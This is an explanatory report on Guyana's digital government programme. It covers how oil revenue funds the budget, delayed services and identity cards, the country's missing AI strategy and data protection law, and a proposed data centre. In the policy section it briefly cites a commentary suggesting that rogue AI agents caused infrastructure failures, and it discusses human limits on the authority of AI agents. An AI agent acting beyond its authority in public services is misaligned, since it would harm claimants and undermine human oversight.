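# Guyana: digital government paid for with oil revenue, AI policy, and AI at the UN Security Council

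## How does oil money reach Guyana's digital programme, and who runs it?

Guyana is an English-speaking republic on the north coast of South America that gained independence from Britain in 1966. It belongs to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional bloc with its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana's capital. The population is small and, according to official figures, growing very fast. The census of September 2022 counted 878,674 people. *Budget 2026*, the finance minister's January speech to the National Assembly, put the population at 1,025,334 by the end of 2025 (Singh, 2026). The later figure is an estimate from administrative records, so it deserves less trust than the census.

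A consortium led by ExxonMobil produced the first oil from the offshore Stabroek Block in December 2019. Guyana produced 261.1 million barrels in 2025, when, according to Singh's tables, the country's real output was about six and a half times its 2019 level. Excluding petroleum, output rose 58%, which would still be a boom in most countries. The People's Progressive Party/Civic returned to office in August 2020 and won re-election on 1 September 2025 with a seven-seat majority. For the new term it has promised a "Digital Guyana", a wide expansion of digital government, meaning public services, records and payments that run through shared online systems.

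### From the oilfield to the budget

Most of the state's oil income starts as cargoes of crude. Under the 2016 contract for the Stabroek Block, the companies may take up to 75% of output to recover their costs. They split the rest, called profit oil, evenly with the state. The government therefore gets an eighth of production while the companies recover costs at the full rate. It also receives a 2% royalty. In 2025, 32 of the 260 cargoes, or 12.3%, belonged to the government, which is consistent with a one-eighth share.

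This income goes into the Natural Resource Fund (NRF), Guyana's sovereign wealth fund, which operates under a 2021 law. In 2025 the fund received about US$2,126 million in profit oil and US$330.7 million in royalties, according to Singh, plus a US$15 million signing bonus for a new shallow-water block, for a total of US$2,471.5 million.

How much may leave the fund in a given year depends on what came in the year before. The law sorts those deposits into bands and sets a percentage for each. Since an amendment in 2024, the government may withdraw all of the first US$1 billion, 95% of the second and 90% of the third. Annual deposits have yet to pass US$3 billion, so the bands above that have not mattered. For 2026 the sum, in millions of US dollars, runs:

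1,000 + (0.95 × 1,000) + (0.90 × 471.5) = 2,374.35

The withdrawal in Singh's tables is US$2,374.3 million, so the percentages reproduce the official figure almost exactly.

The original schedule was much tighter, releasing 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of successive US$500 million bands and very little above that. The change took effect in 2024, and its effect shows in that year's accounts. *Budget Estimates 2026 Volume 2* (2026), from Guyana's Ministry of Finance, records a budgeted withdrawal of G$240.1 billion for 2024 (US$1.15 billion at G$208.5 to the dollar, the rate implicit in the 2026 budget) and an actual withdrawal of G$329.9 billion. The old bands would have released not much more than US$1.25 billion of the 2025 deposits, while the new ones release 96% of them.

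Under these terms, the NRF works mainly as a one-year holding account, though it does retain some money. Its balance was US$3.25 billion at the end of 2025, and Singh expected US$3.716 billion a year later. Spending early is defensible in a country short of roads, hospitals and power stations, where a well-chosen project may return more than foreign bonds would. But it leaves public spending exposed to the oil price, with a year's delay. Guyana exported about 16% more crude in 2025 than in 2024, but the price fell by 14.5%, and the permitted withdrawal fell from US$2.463 billion in 2025 to US$2.374 billion in 2026. The ministry's indicative figures still show the withdrawal rising to G$903.8 billion by 2029, after two more production vessels start up in 2027.

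Once the National Assembly approves a withdrawal, the money moves to the Consolidated Fund, the state's general account, where it mixes with taxes, loans and other government money. Kaieteur News (2026), a private Georgetown daily, reported that the Assembly passed the 2026 budget on 13 February after five days of debate and five of line-by-line consideration. The Parliament of Guyana's *Appropriation Act 2026* (2026), which gives ministries legal authority to spend, appeared in the Official Gazette five days later.

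### Oil's share of the 2026 budget

The budget comes to G$1.558 trillion, or about US$7.5 billion. The NRF withdrawal, at G$495.0 billion, equals 31.8% of it. Singh's fiscal table uses a slightly smaller spending total of G$1.519 trillion, probably because it leaves out repayments of loan principal, and on that basis the money comes from these places:

| Source, 2026 | G$ billion | Share of spending |
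|---|---|---|
| Taxes, fees and other ordinary revenue | 514.1 | 33.8% |
| Natural Resource Fund withdrawal | 495.0 | 32.6% |
| Net borrowing at home and abroad | 448.9 | 29.5% |
| Carbon credits and forest-protection payments | 57.4 | 3.8% |
| Grants and capital revenue | 4.0 | 0.3% |

Oil pays for about a third of the budget directly. Counting indirect effects, the share is larger, because some of the tax comes from firms and workers whose earnings depend on the oil industry. The government counts the oil withdrawal as revenue and still has a deficit of G$448.9 billion, or 7.7% of GDP. Without the withdrawal, the deficit would be G$943.9 billion, around 16% of GDP.

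The digital programme is small compared with these sums. Most of it falls under one budget programme, Telecommunications and Innovation, in the Office of the Prime Minister. Guyana's Ministry of Finance allocated that programme G$21.856 billion (US$105 million) for 2026, or 1.4% of the budget. The year's oil withdrawal is more than 22 times that amount. The allocation was up from G$9.9 billion in 2024 and G$16.7 billion in 2025.

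Nearly two thirds of the 2026 money, G$13.65 billion, is for a single capital project of the National Data Management Authority (NDMA), the state agency that runs government networks, data centre services and public-sector cybersecurity. The Ministry of Finance's *Central Government Development Programme Capital Projects Profiles* (2026) puts the project's total cost at G$39.6 billion between 2023 and 2029. The ministry had spent G$20.9 billion of that before 2026. If this year's allocation is spent in full, 2026 will be the peak year, with only about G$5.1 billion left for 2027 to 2029.

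Some of what the project buys falls outside digital government in the ordinary sense. The profile lists an expansion of the Safe Country Programme, a surveillance-camera scheme; a system for enrolling people and issuing national identity cards; and electronic gates and other border controls. The NDMA's capital budget is therefore higher than the cost of putting services online.

The G$21.856 billion also excludes some spending on digital services. The finance ministry's procurement board has G$145.2 million to strengthen its own work, including a move towards electronic tendering, and the revenue authority runs its own online tax services. When members of the Assembly asked about digital systems in February, Singh distinguished the ICT allocations already in the budget from "more substantial investments" in new systems, Kaieteur News (2026) reported. The programme total is best read as the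 core of the digital budget, though it also includes some policing and border equipment.

### What "oil-funded" can mean

In one sense, it is fair to say that oil revenue pays for Guyana's digital programme. Without the withdrawal from the Natural Resource Fund (NRF), the state could hardly run a budget of this size, and a data agency's capital project would be easy to postpone. Oil is probably why Guyana can afford the programme at this scale.

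The Ministry of Finance's standard form for capital projects does not show whether oil money bought any particular server or identity card. It has separate entries for foreign loans and grants, central government money and money from other local agencies, but none for the NRF. When a loan pays for something, the form lists the lender. For example, the ministry attributed G$8.6 billion of the G$8.75 billion cost of solar panels for the airport and government buildings to India and the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poorer countries. On the NDMA's form, the foreign entries are all zero, and central government pays the whole G$39.6 billion.

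Even so, some of the money may be borrowed, because central government's pool includes loans with no project attached. For 2026 the ministry expects G$162.8 billion in such foreign cash loans, almost exactly as much as it expects in loans for named projects. If every dollar of spending drew on the pool in the same proportions, the NDMA's G$13.65 billion would include about G$4.4 billion from the oil fund and G$4.0 billion of borrowing. This split is only an accounting convention, but the published figures don't allow a closer estimate.

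From 2025 to 2026, the oil withdrawal fell by G$17.2 billion while the Telecommunications and Innovation programme grew by G$5.1 billion, or 31%, so the programme's extra money did not come from a larger oil withdrawal. The government covered this growth, and a G$207 billion rise in overall spending, mainly by widening the deficit by G$139.9 billion, with help from higher taxes and hoped-for carbon credit sales. Oil revenue still supports the borrowing, since it probably makes lenders more willing to lend.

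### Who is in charge

The NDMA is a statutory agency under a 1983 law, so it has its own legal existence and a minister cannot simply close it. The law predates the public internet, and much of the agency's present work on networks, cybersecurity and identity systems came later. In 2016 the government merged the NDMA with its eGovernment project and a laptop distribution scheme, which brought the state's network and the people who ran it into the agency.

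The Authority now answers to the Office of the Prime Minister, Mark Phillips, where Kwame McCoy also serves as a minister. Responsibilities within that office are less clearly organised than the 2016 merger would suggest, because Guyana's Ministry of Finance listed "eGovernance", the NDMA and a Digital Identity Card Registry separately among the seven activities in the Telecommunications and Innovation programme. *Volume 2* gives a single figure of G$8.2 billion for the running costs of all seven, so the NDMA's share is unclear. Staff costs across the programme rise from G$75.7 million in 2025 to G$319.8 million in 2026. The most likely reason is the registry, which plans to have 14 regional offices for the E-ID, the electronic identity card meant to give access to public services.

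On paper, the Prime Minister's office has the broadest responsibilities. The programme's stated tasks include building and running eGovernment systems, setting standards for government information systems and coordinating ICT across government. Two other ministries have tasks that sound similar.

One is the Ministry of Public Service, Government Efficiency and Implementation. Its 2026 budget is about G$8.1 billion, nearly all of it for training and scholarships. A new programme for efficiency and implementation has G$49.6 million, or roughly US$238,000. It is meant to streamline procedures, advance "digital integration", monitor citizens' complaints and see that "transformational projects" across government finish on time and within budget. Its one published target is to identify 25 government processes for streamlining in 2026, up from two in 2025. The Prime Minister's programme has about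 440 times as much money. The new programme's description gives it no means of compelling a larger office to change its plans, though backing from the president or cabinet could still make it powerful.

The Ministry of Finance also has a role, through its public financial management programme, which is responsible for managing, monitoring and supporting "the IT systems of the Government of Guyana". This probably means the accounting and payment systems, since the rest of the programme concerns the treasury and the budget. Read literally, though, it also covers the NDMA's work.

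Suppose a ministry wants to put a permit online. The efficiency unit could redesign the procedure, the NDMA could build and host the system, the card registry could verify the applicant, and the finance ministry might support the payment. That division could work well. But if the permit is late, or two offices disagree about whether to simplify the form before or after the software is written, it is unclear who should step in, because the budget papers give both the Prime Minister's office and the efficiency unit a claim to coordinate. Singh's passage on Digital Guyana doesn't resolve this, since it announces three new apps without naming an office responsible for any of them.

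After the 2025 election the government also announced a chief technology officer. An officer with authority over all these bodies could resolve most of the overlap. The post's place among them is unclear, however, because the 2026 estimates list no duties or funding for the officer under any of the three programmes that share responsibility for government IT.

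## What has the digital programme delivered, and what is late?

On 22 September 2025, at his first press conference after winning re-election, President Irfaan Ali said that most government services would be fully digital by the end of June 2026. Village Voice News (2025) reported that the new platform would handle passports, birth certificates, driver's licences, identity cards, tax filing, business registration, housing applications and bill payments. By late 2026 people could file tax returns, apply for land and book passport appointments online, but for many services the website covered only the first steps. The busiest new part of the programme was a chain of physical offices.

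### How the parts should work together

Under the government's plan, a driver renewing her licence, for example, would sign in to one website, the MyGuyana Citizen Portal. Her E-ID would confirm her identity by matching a biometric, such as a fingerprint, to a single identifier that every agency uses. The licensing agency would find her record in its own database and fetch anything else it needed from other agencies, so she would not have to bring photocopies. She would then pay from a bank account or phone, and the agency would issue the licence once the payment cleared. An AI assistant called AskGov would guide her if she got stuck. The bank connection appears in *President Ali and PPP/C set bold Digital Guyana agenda*, a June 2025 government statement from the Guyana High Commission in South Africa, and most of the rest appears in Singh's budget speech.

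Every step depends on the others. Someone without an E-ID must prove her identity another way, a clerk has to find any record that exists only on paper, and an applicant has to pay a cashier in person if the online form has no payment link.

Padna, the Guyana Revenue Authority's mobile app, already does a small part of this. It lets people show a driver's licence, vehicle registration or tax certificate on a phone, and a bank can use a look-up tool to check that the document is valid. This works because the Authority issues all of these documents itself. The wider plan is harder because it needs agencies to trust each other's records.

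### Identity cards and the portal

The Digital Identity Card Registry enrolled just over 4,700 people in 2025, according to Singh, or fewer than one resident in 200. It issues one card to citizens and another to foreign residents with valid work permits. The NDMA's G$39.6 billion (US$190 million) capital project includes the cost of the E-ID. Enrolment has surely grown since 2025, because the registry now has desks in regional service centres. In its September 2026 progress summary, the government said the rollout was continuing but gave no new total. Until most adults hold a card, agencies will need a second way to check identity for nearly everything they put online.

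The portal has lagged behind the announcements about it. The June 2025 statement described its launch as "upcoming". In January 2026 Singh said the government "will develop" it. In September Prime Minister Mark Phillips listed it among continuing efforts to modernise services, along with AskGov and the complaints app Citizen Connect, according to Kaieteur News' *PM Phillips* (2026). These statements don't show that a citizen could complete the licence renewal described above on the portal.

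### Payments

In February 2026 Ali told an energy conference in Georgetown that a national payment platform had launched and that two local banks were ready for fully digital operations, according to the Department of Public Information's *Guyana advancing rapidly toward a fully digital economy*. Nine months later he again announced a national payment system, with a launch date at the end of 2026.

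The second announcement came with an agreement that Ali and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, signed at the Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda, according to Ignite News' *National digital payment system expected to launch by year end* (2026). The system will draw on India's Unified Payments Interface, which lets customers of different banks pay each other directly, usually from a phone. Guyana is sending more than 20 people to India for training, and India is sending a technical team. The two announcements may concern different layers of one project, but neither shows that the public could use the system.

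A launch of some kind by 31 December is still possible, but wide use by then is not very likely. As of early November, the government had not said which banks would take part or how customers would get access, and it had not published a price. People can already use older options, including Mobile Money Guyana, a phone payment service that lets self-employed workers pay their national insurance contributions.

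### Internet access outside the capital

Connectivity has the best reported results of any part of the programme. Phillips said in September that high-speed internet was available at more than 3,800 public locations and had reached all 253 hinterland, remote and rural communities. It also reached 97% of schools, 92% of health facilities and every fire station. Between 2021 and 2026 the government put nearly G$1.8 billion (US$8.6 million) into computer hubs in the hinterland, where more than 3,000 people from 200 communities received training. About three quarters of them were women.

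These figures cover public buildings and public spaces. A village counts as connected if its school or health post has a link, even when no household does, and a shared connection is poorly suited to checking a medical record or a bank balance. The figures also don't cover speed or outages. Still, a working link at a health post makes remote consultations possible, which may matter more than any app to a village days from Georgetown by river.

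### Hospital records

The Ministry of Health began digitising patient records at Georgetown Public Hospital, the country's main public hospital, in March 2025. According to Caribbean Today's *Guyana Plans to Digitize Government Services By Mid-2026*, the records were due to go live by the end of March 2026 and digitisation was due to finish by the middle of the year. Davis reports in *Guyana government to fully digitise services by mid-2026* that an online appointment system, on trial at one Georgetown polyclinic, was to reach the hospital in early 2026 and regional clinics later.

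The cost is hard to isolate. The Department of Public Information's *Budget 2026 Cements Economic Growth and Continued Progress For All Guyanese* lists a national electronic health records system within a G$161.1 billion (US$773 million) health budget, most of which goes to other things.

It is unclear whether the hospital met either date. On 23 April, three weeks after the records should have gone live, Ali said a future "power card" would link the E-ID to a patient's full medical history. The government's September press release summarising digital progress covered taxes, housing, passports and identity cards, but not health records. The omission is weak evidence, but a live record system at the biggest hospital would have been an obvious success to include, so the project is probably late or only partly in use.

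### The mid-2026 deadline

That September summary is the best available test of Ali's promise because it draws on the government's own Mid-Year Report. It reports 79 services online, according to Kaieteur News' *79 government services now available online* (2026), which carried the official text. The article doesn't give the total number of services, so 79 could be most of them or a modest fraction. It also doesn't separate services that citizens can complete online from those that only accept a form.

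Looking at individual services is more useful. The table adds later evidence from two news articles. Kaieteur News' *‘No more buying driver’s licences’* (2026) covers driving tests, and Ignite News' *NIS portal to expand online services with payments in February 2027* (2026) covers the National Insurance Scheme (NIS), which pays pensions and sickness benefits.

| Service | What people could do online | What remained |
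|---|---|---|
| Passport | Apply and book an appointment, from June 2026 | The appointment itself |
| Income tax | File a return by website or app | Payment by debit card or mobile money, due by the end of 2026 |
| Driver's licence | Sit the theory test, from November 2026 | The practical test |
| Land and housing | Apply for a lot or for building help | A decision on 44% of the half-year's 4,292 single-window applications |
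| National insurance | Register, see contributions, send queries | Contribution payments, due February 2027; claims, no date |

The passport system was due by the end of 2025 and arrived about six months late, just inside the wider deadline. Some of the remaining steps are reasonable, since a road test has to be taken in person. But payments and insurance claims are ordinary online functions, and they were missing, so these services were not "fully" digital by the end of June. If the promise meant only that people could start most transactions online, the government may have come close to keeping it.

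At a training event in late 2025, Ali gave Singh eight months to fully digitise the NIS and gave another minister five months to digitise the personnel records of the whole public service, according to the Department of Public Information's *President Ali sets deadlines for full digitalisation*. The NIS deadline passed by about July 2026. Online contribution payments will come at least six months after that, and online claims, which matter most to people who are ill or retiring, will come later still.

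### Who uses the services

Padna has more than 84,000 registered users, but registrations are easy to collect, and the figure includes anyone who installed the app and never opened it again. Filed returns and court cases are better evidence of what the programme has delivered.

Taxpayers filed more than 85,000 returns through the revenue authority's website in the first half of 2026. This shows that people are using the site, though one business may file many returns in six months. For 2025, Singh counted people instead. Over 68,000 filed electronically, 48% more than the year before, while the number filing in person fell by 49,838, or 28%. He presented the fall as a shift to e-filing, but his percentages imply that only about 22,000 more people filed electronically, which explains less than half of the drop. They also imply that about 128,000 people still filed in person, nearly twice as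 many as filed online.

The tax authority received 9,554 electronic payments in 2025, worth G$87.5 billion in total. The average payment was about G$9.2 million (US$44,000), which suggests that companies made most of them.

The courts have done well by comparison. Lawyers and litigants have filed 9,962 cases through the electronic system that the higher courts introduced in 2024, 7,946 of them in 2025. The number is much smaller than the tax figures, but each case is a completed filing, and courts almost everywhere run on paper.

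At the NIS, by contrast, the new platform has barely begun. On 3 December 2026 Ali reported about 3,300 registrations, 2,523 cards issued and almost 4,500 people who had looked up their contributions. That last figure is equal to little more than 1% of the 369,270 people in work in Guyana at the end of 2024. The function is useful because it lets workers see whether their employers have paid in. A much simpler tool has reached more people. Pensioners must regularly prove that they are alive, and the scheme lets them do so by WhatsApp video call, a service that averaged over 23,000 users at the end of 2025. More than 40,000 pensioners still collected their money manually in September 2026, as Singh acknowledged in Kaieteur News' *‘40,000 NIS pensioners still stuck in the line’* (2026). A better website will not move them to bank payments if they lack an account or prefer cash.

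The largest new flow of users has gone to physical offices. Since December 2025 the government has opened service centres in six of the country's ten regions, each offering tax, passport and civil registration services in one building. Kaieteur News' *Service centres processed over 204,000 transactions since December* (2026) gives the total as transactions in the headline, but the text has 204,000 Guyanese. That would be a fifth of the population, so "transactions" is the safer reading. The centres cannot work without digital records and networks, so they are partly a digital success. Their use also suggests that many people want a shorter journey and a clerk who can sort out problems.

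### The Guyana Digital School

The government launched the Guyana Digital School, an online learning platform, in December 2025, after spending G$310.5 million (US$1.5 million) on it that year. More than 22,000 students have registered, and the school is open to students from other CARICOM countries. Spending in 2025 was about US$68 per registered student. Almost all of that money was spent before teaching started, so the figure is closer to a construction cost than to the yearly cost of educating someone.

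It is still unclear how much students learn on the platform. A registration doesn't show that a student finished a course, passed an exam or came back after the first week, and the total of 22,000 gives little information about pupils in the hinterland, who arguably need an online school the most. Numbers of active students and exam results would be far more informative, particularly for CARICOM governments deciding whether to send their own students. The platform is also used for driver education. The government put the driver's theory test on it in November 2026, and driver education is due to enter the school curriculum from 2027.

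### AI in public services

The government labels many of these projects as AI. Fewer are running, and some of those may involve very little AI.

Police cameras are the largest system in use. In the first half of 2026 the police spent G$3.6 billion (US$17.3 million) to complete 193 "intelligent video surveillance" sites and were working on another 260, according to Kaieteur News' *$3.6B spent on police intelligent surveillance sites* (2026). Software in such systems analyses the footage, for instance to find a vehicle or flag a movement. The number of sites doesn't measure how often the software is right or how many cases it has helped to solve.

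The online driving test is also running. Zulfikar Ally, the minister responsible for government efficiency, told students that AI would judge their answers and that "it doesn't discriminate". A test with fixed correct answers needs only an answer key, so this is probably ordinary automatic marking. It may still cut corruption, which was Ally's main point, because an examiner can no longer sell a pass in the theory test. Corruption remains possible in the practical test, where a human still decides the result.

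The 2026 budget gives G$382.9 million (US$1.8 million) to automated speed ticketing, in which cameras record speeding vehicles and the system issues the fines. Singh listed road safety among the areas where government already uses digital tools, so ticketing is much further along than the more ambitious police plans. Ali has described "smart" stations with online reporting, links to national databases and round-the-clock AI support, with full surveillance coverage by 2030, according to the radio station RTC 89 FM. The plans reportedly also include crime prediction, which would be much more consequential than ticketing because a forecast trained on past arrests can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods whether or not crime is higher there.

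AskGov is still a plan, and so is the "AI backbone" for the NIS, as far as the evidence shows. A letter in Kaieteur News by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, *Guyana's AI push needs authority limits for agents* (2026), cites a government announcement for both the backbone and the crime prediction. When Ali described the NIS platform in December, he listed registration, record checks and queries, followed by payments and claims. A conventional database can do all of that. AI could later help match old paper contributions to the right worker or spot employers who underpay, but the scheme first needs reliable digital records.

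Health is at a similar stage. Kaieteur News (2026) reported that at the April seminar, which the Ministry of Health held with Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, Health Minister Frank Anthony described work on standard treatment guidelines for conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. A school screening programme has reached tens of thousands of children, and the ministry is analysing the results. This work is useful with or without AI. The AI projects were mostly still plans. Ali spoke of forecasting the country's health needs over 25 years and of a regional data centre to keep health data under national control. Starting with guidelines and data makes sense, because a diagnostic tool is hard to evaluate in a hospital without an agreed standard of care.

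### Outside measurements and security

Kaieteur News' *‘Guyana lagging behind in digital trade race’* (2026) summarised what a report by the Inter-American Development Bank, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization found about Guyana. In 2024, 83% of the population used the internet, more than in several neighbouring economies, and fixed broadband cost less than 2% of national income per head, among the lowest shares in the region.

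The second number probably makes broadband look more affordable than it is for many families, because oil has raised average national income much faster than it can have raised a typical household's pay. The report also puts exports of digitally delivered services, such as software or remote accounting, at less than 1% of GDP, but oil makes that share look smaller by inflating GDP. Their share of all service exports is a fairer measure, and at about 13% it is still well below the shares in Brazil, Costa Rica and Suriname. Guyana has also not signed up to two sets of World Trade Organization rules, one on competition in telecommunications and the other on the domestic regulation of services.

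This evidence suggests that Guyana's digital economy is limited less often by internet access than by what firms can sell online, and that a state programme centred on cards and portals will do little about that directly. It does not measure whether a passport website works.

More online services also give attackers more targets. Guyana recorded 1.1 million cyber-attacks in the first six months of 2026, or about 6,000 a day, according to Kaieteur News' *1.1M cyber-attacks hit Guyana in just six months* (2026). Most attacks in counts this large are usually automated probes that fail. A single successful theft from the identity card database would matter more than all of them, because people can't replace stolen fingerprints the way they can replace passwords.

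The NDMA issued 43 cybersecurity policies for the public sector in April 2024, before most of the services described here opened. The policies give agencies a common standard, which matters because a weakness in one ministry can expose records shared with the others. Their value depends on whether agencies follow them. To judge that, it would help to know how many agencies have passed an audit, how quickly they fix known flaws and how many intrusions have succeeded.

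## What AI policy does Guyana have, at home and with CARICOM?

As of December 2026, Guyana has no AI law, no AI regulator and no published national AI strategy. Older laws on data, identity cards and computer crime cover parts of the subject, but the most useful of them is not in force. The government has done more to attract AI companies, at least on paper.

The entry for Guyana in the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026) reads "no AI strategy". Sharukh Hussain, who directs the innovation unit in Guyana's Office of the Prime Minister, sat on the Task Force and would presumably have corrected the entry if it were wrong. Some websites claim that a strategy exists. One of them, the anonymous A32i Guyana, describes a "National AI and Digital Strategy" that the government supposedly unveiled in 2024, but no such document has surfaced. The site's information is probably careless or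 old, since it also refers to a Ministry of Public Telecommunications, although the Prime Minister's office now handles telecommunications.

Ministers use the word "strategy" more loosely. At an energy conference in February 2026, Zulfikar Ally, the minister for government efficiency, called the AI push part of a long-term national strategy, according to the Department of Public Information's *Min Ally says digitalisation, data centres and AI central*. The foreign minister has said that the government was developing an AI framework. A written strategy could settle which office is responsible when an AI system fails, which the budget papers don't specify.

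The lack of a strategy also affects Guyana's international ranking. The consultancy Oxford Insights placed it 144th of 195 countries in its 2025 index of government readiness for AI. Guyana is fourth of the 14 ranked CARICOM members in the Task Force's table, so a commentary in Village Voice News (2026) was too harsh in putting it in the bloc's lower tier. In the same table, Guyana's 2024 score was 37.23 and Jamaica's was 37.79. Jamaica then published policy recommendations and rose from 122nd to 93rd. Publishing policy documents seems to improve a government's ranking, so the index is a weak guide to how well governments use AI.

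### The laws that apply indirectly

The Parliament of Guyana's *Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023) appeared in the Official Gazette on 19 July 2023, and the president signed the Act four weeks later. The Act provides for a Data Protection Commissioner and fines of G$20 million (about US$96,000). But it takes effect only when the government issues a commencement order, and more than three years later there is no sign of one. Chabrol (2026) reported in *Digital ID law now active, but data protection act still not operational* that the government had still not issued the order as of 1 April. In July the Caribbean AI Task Force listed the Act as "not fully in force".

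However, Prime Minister Phillips announced in February 2026 that Aneal Giddings, a former deputy chief elections officer, had been appointed data commissioner (Chabrol, 2026, *Former top GECOM official now data commissioner*). Giddings can prepare guidance and recruit staff, but he probably can't give agencies orders or fine them until the Act commences.

The Digital Identity Card Act, also from 2023, came into force on 31 March 2026. Enrolment was already under way in 2025, before the Act was in force, and has continued without a working data protection law. In News Source Guyana's *Government working on Data Protection laws*, Phillips responded that enrolment relies on information people have already given to other state institutions. The government says it will ask for more sensitive data only once the Data Protection Act is operating. This reduces the risk, but linking old records to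 a single identifier still makes them more revealing, and more valuable to a thief, than they were in separate offices.

Bringing its data protection law into force would not by itself give Guyana a working regulator. Jamaica's data protection law passed in 2020 and took effect in December 2023. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Data defence delay* (2026) reports that the Jamaican regulator said in July it needed another two years before it could fully enforce the law, because it lacked staff, technology and training. Full enforcement would then come eight years after the law passed. Guyana has more money to spend on a regulator than most of its neighbours, but it would recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

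The Cybercrime Act of 2018, which is in force, criminalises breaking into computer systems and interfering with data, among other offences. It would apply to someone who used an AI tool to break into the identity card database, but it offers little protection when an agency runs an AI system badly without breaking the law.

### When software wrongly refuses a benefit

Old paper records are a likely source of errors for the National Insurance Scheme's (NIS) promised "AI backbone". Suppose the scheme digitised these records and its software credited some of a security guard's contributions to another worker with a similar name. If she fell ill and claimed sickness benefit, the scheme would count too few weeks and refuse her claim.

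The guard would naturally look to the Data Protection Act for help. Data protection laws normally let people see the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. European data protection law, which has influenced several Caribbean statutes, also restricts important decisions made by software alone. The guard can't use any rights the Guyanese Act gives her until it comes into force. Even then, correcting the record would not automatically get her the money.

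The other two statutes are a poor fit for an accidental matching error. The Digital Identity Card Act might matter if the mix-up began with her card, and the Cybercrime Act might matter if someone had tampered with her record.

She would have to use the older remedies of appealing within the scheme or asking a court to review the decision. A public body is responsible for its decisions whether a clerk or a program prepared them, so the NIS could not defend itself by blaming the software. In practice, though, she may not know that software made the decision or which record it used, and Guyana has no AI-specific rule that would make the scheme tell her, keep a log or measure how often it refuses valid claims. A lawyer could also easily cost more than a few weeks of sickness benefit.

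Kaieteur News' *No hiding behind the algorithm* (2026), a letter to the editor, argues that banks, businesses and ministries in Guyana are liable for their AI agents, including chatbots that answer questions about fees and eligibility. This is probably right for simple cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The decision doesn't bind Guyanese courts, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its own website.

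Liability is harder to assign when an agent takes a series of actions, a foreign vendor supplies the model and the contract limits the vendor's responsibility. The customer may still have a claim against the bank or ministry, but it is much less clear who ultimately pays. Courts could settle this case by case, but that would take years in a small country with few such disputes. A short statute that set the burden of proof and required agencies to keep records would be quicker.

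### Agents, deepfakes and the official reply

Other critics want limits set on AI before anything goes wrong. In a September letter in Kaieteur News, Gleb Tsipursky called for limits on the authority of AI agents, meaning software that can take actions as well as answer questions. At the NIS, for example, an agent might be allowed to flag a missing contribution, but a person would have to approve any refusal or stopped pension. This would slow some decisions, but it would be fairly cheap to adopt now, while most of the systems are still plans.

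Persaud (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Rogue Agents and the Vulnerability of Modern Infrastructure* that a series of technical failures in the United States, which affected banks, aviation and a classified network, raises questions beyond the official explanations. The failures are weak evidence about rogue AI unless someone shows that an agent caused them. They are better evidence that many services can stop at once when they share the same systems, and Guyana is now moving its own services onto shared systems.

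Kaieteur News' *Why Guyana's cyber laws need an AI renaissance* (2026) argues for a deepfake law and describes the country's politics as "dangerously exposed" to convincing fabrications. A person can make a fake video of a candidate without breaking into any computer, so the Cybercrime Act's offences on illegal access would not apply, though laws on fraud or defamation might. The Caribbean AI Task Force cites a recent example from Ireland, where fake videos in the style of the national broadcaster showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the presidential race two days before the 2025 election. Connolly won anyway, which suggests that a quick public correction can work, but Caribbean newsrooms have fewer people to make one. A badly drafted law could let ministers suppress satire, so the safest version would cover only deliberate deception about things like candidacies and voting arrangements.

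Officials accept that AI needs governing. Kwame McCoy, a minister in the Prime Minister's office, told the Inter-Parliamentary Union that AI is "a present governance reality", according to Guyana Times' *McCoy highlights Guyana’s strides in AI healthcare impact*. On 29 September 2026, President Ali opened an international aviation safety forum in Georgetown. He asked the delegates to work towards an AI strategy for aviation and urged an expert group to examine the safety questions quickly, according to Ignite News' *President calls for AI strategy to address aviation safety, regulation and equity* (2026). He warned that if AI is built out unequally, countries will have different rules and some will be left behind.

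Ali's proposal makes sense for aviation because a UN agency already maintains international safety standards and could add rules on AI to them. Pensions and policing have no equivalent, so if Guyana wants safeguards there, its own government and National Assembly will have to write them.

### Attracting AI companies

Vice President Bharrat Jagdeo has promised technology parks and incentives for AI companies that set up in Guyana. In Guyana Times' *Guyana to create incentives for AI companies*, he presented the policy as a way to modernise public services, improve accountability and create new industries. The government has not published details of which taxes it would waive, for how long, or what a company would have to do in return.

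Those details matter more than usual in Guyana because oil revenue lets the government offer generous terms to AI companies that may employ few people, import nearly all their equipment and sell to customers abroad. A tax holiday for such a company could cost more than it brings in. Incentives tied to local jobs, training or computing time for Guyanese users would be easier to justify.

### The data centre at Wales

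The largest AI proposal is a data centre at Wales, on the west bank of the Demerara River. On 12 November 2025 the government and Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of AI chips, announced a memorandum of understanding for a site of up to 100 megawatts. Such a memorandum normally doesn't oblige anyone to build or pay.

Cerebras pledged to build and run the centre with its CS-3 computers and to invest in training, research, internships and university partnerships (Cerebras, 2025). The two sides also agreed on data sovereignty (broadly, national control over data) and on new legislation to protect national interests. Guyana Standard reported that the government was preparing the legislation, but no such law has appeared.

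The announcement gave no cost, start date, electricity price or tax terms. It said the machines would "serve international demand" but did not reserve any of the computing power for Guyanese users. Cerebras has since introduced a newer computer, the CS-4, so any final contract may need to specify different equipment.

The centre would get its power "behind the meter", meaning directly from a source at the site and not through the public grid. The gas would come from the Gas-to-Energy pipeline, which is also meant to feed a new 300-megawatt power plant at Wales. Guyana Standard put national peak demand at 221 megawatts, so a full-size centre would need about 45% of that. The proportion would be higher over a year, because a data centre runs day and night while ordinary demand rises and falls. If average demand is about 70% of the peak, which is plausible, the centre running at full load would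 use nearly two thirds as much electricity as everyone on the grid combined.

It is unclear whether the centre would take electricity from the 300-megawatt plant or have its own generators. If it used the plant, only 200 megawatts would remain for a country that already needs 221 at peak, even without growth in demand or stoppages for repairs. Older oil-burning stations would have to cover the difference, which would undercut one of the project's main purposes. If the centre had its own generators, it would not draw on the plant's electricity but would compete with the plant for gas. The government plans a second gas plant of similar size, which would ease the problem, but in November 2025 that plant had neither a contract nor a timeline.

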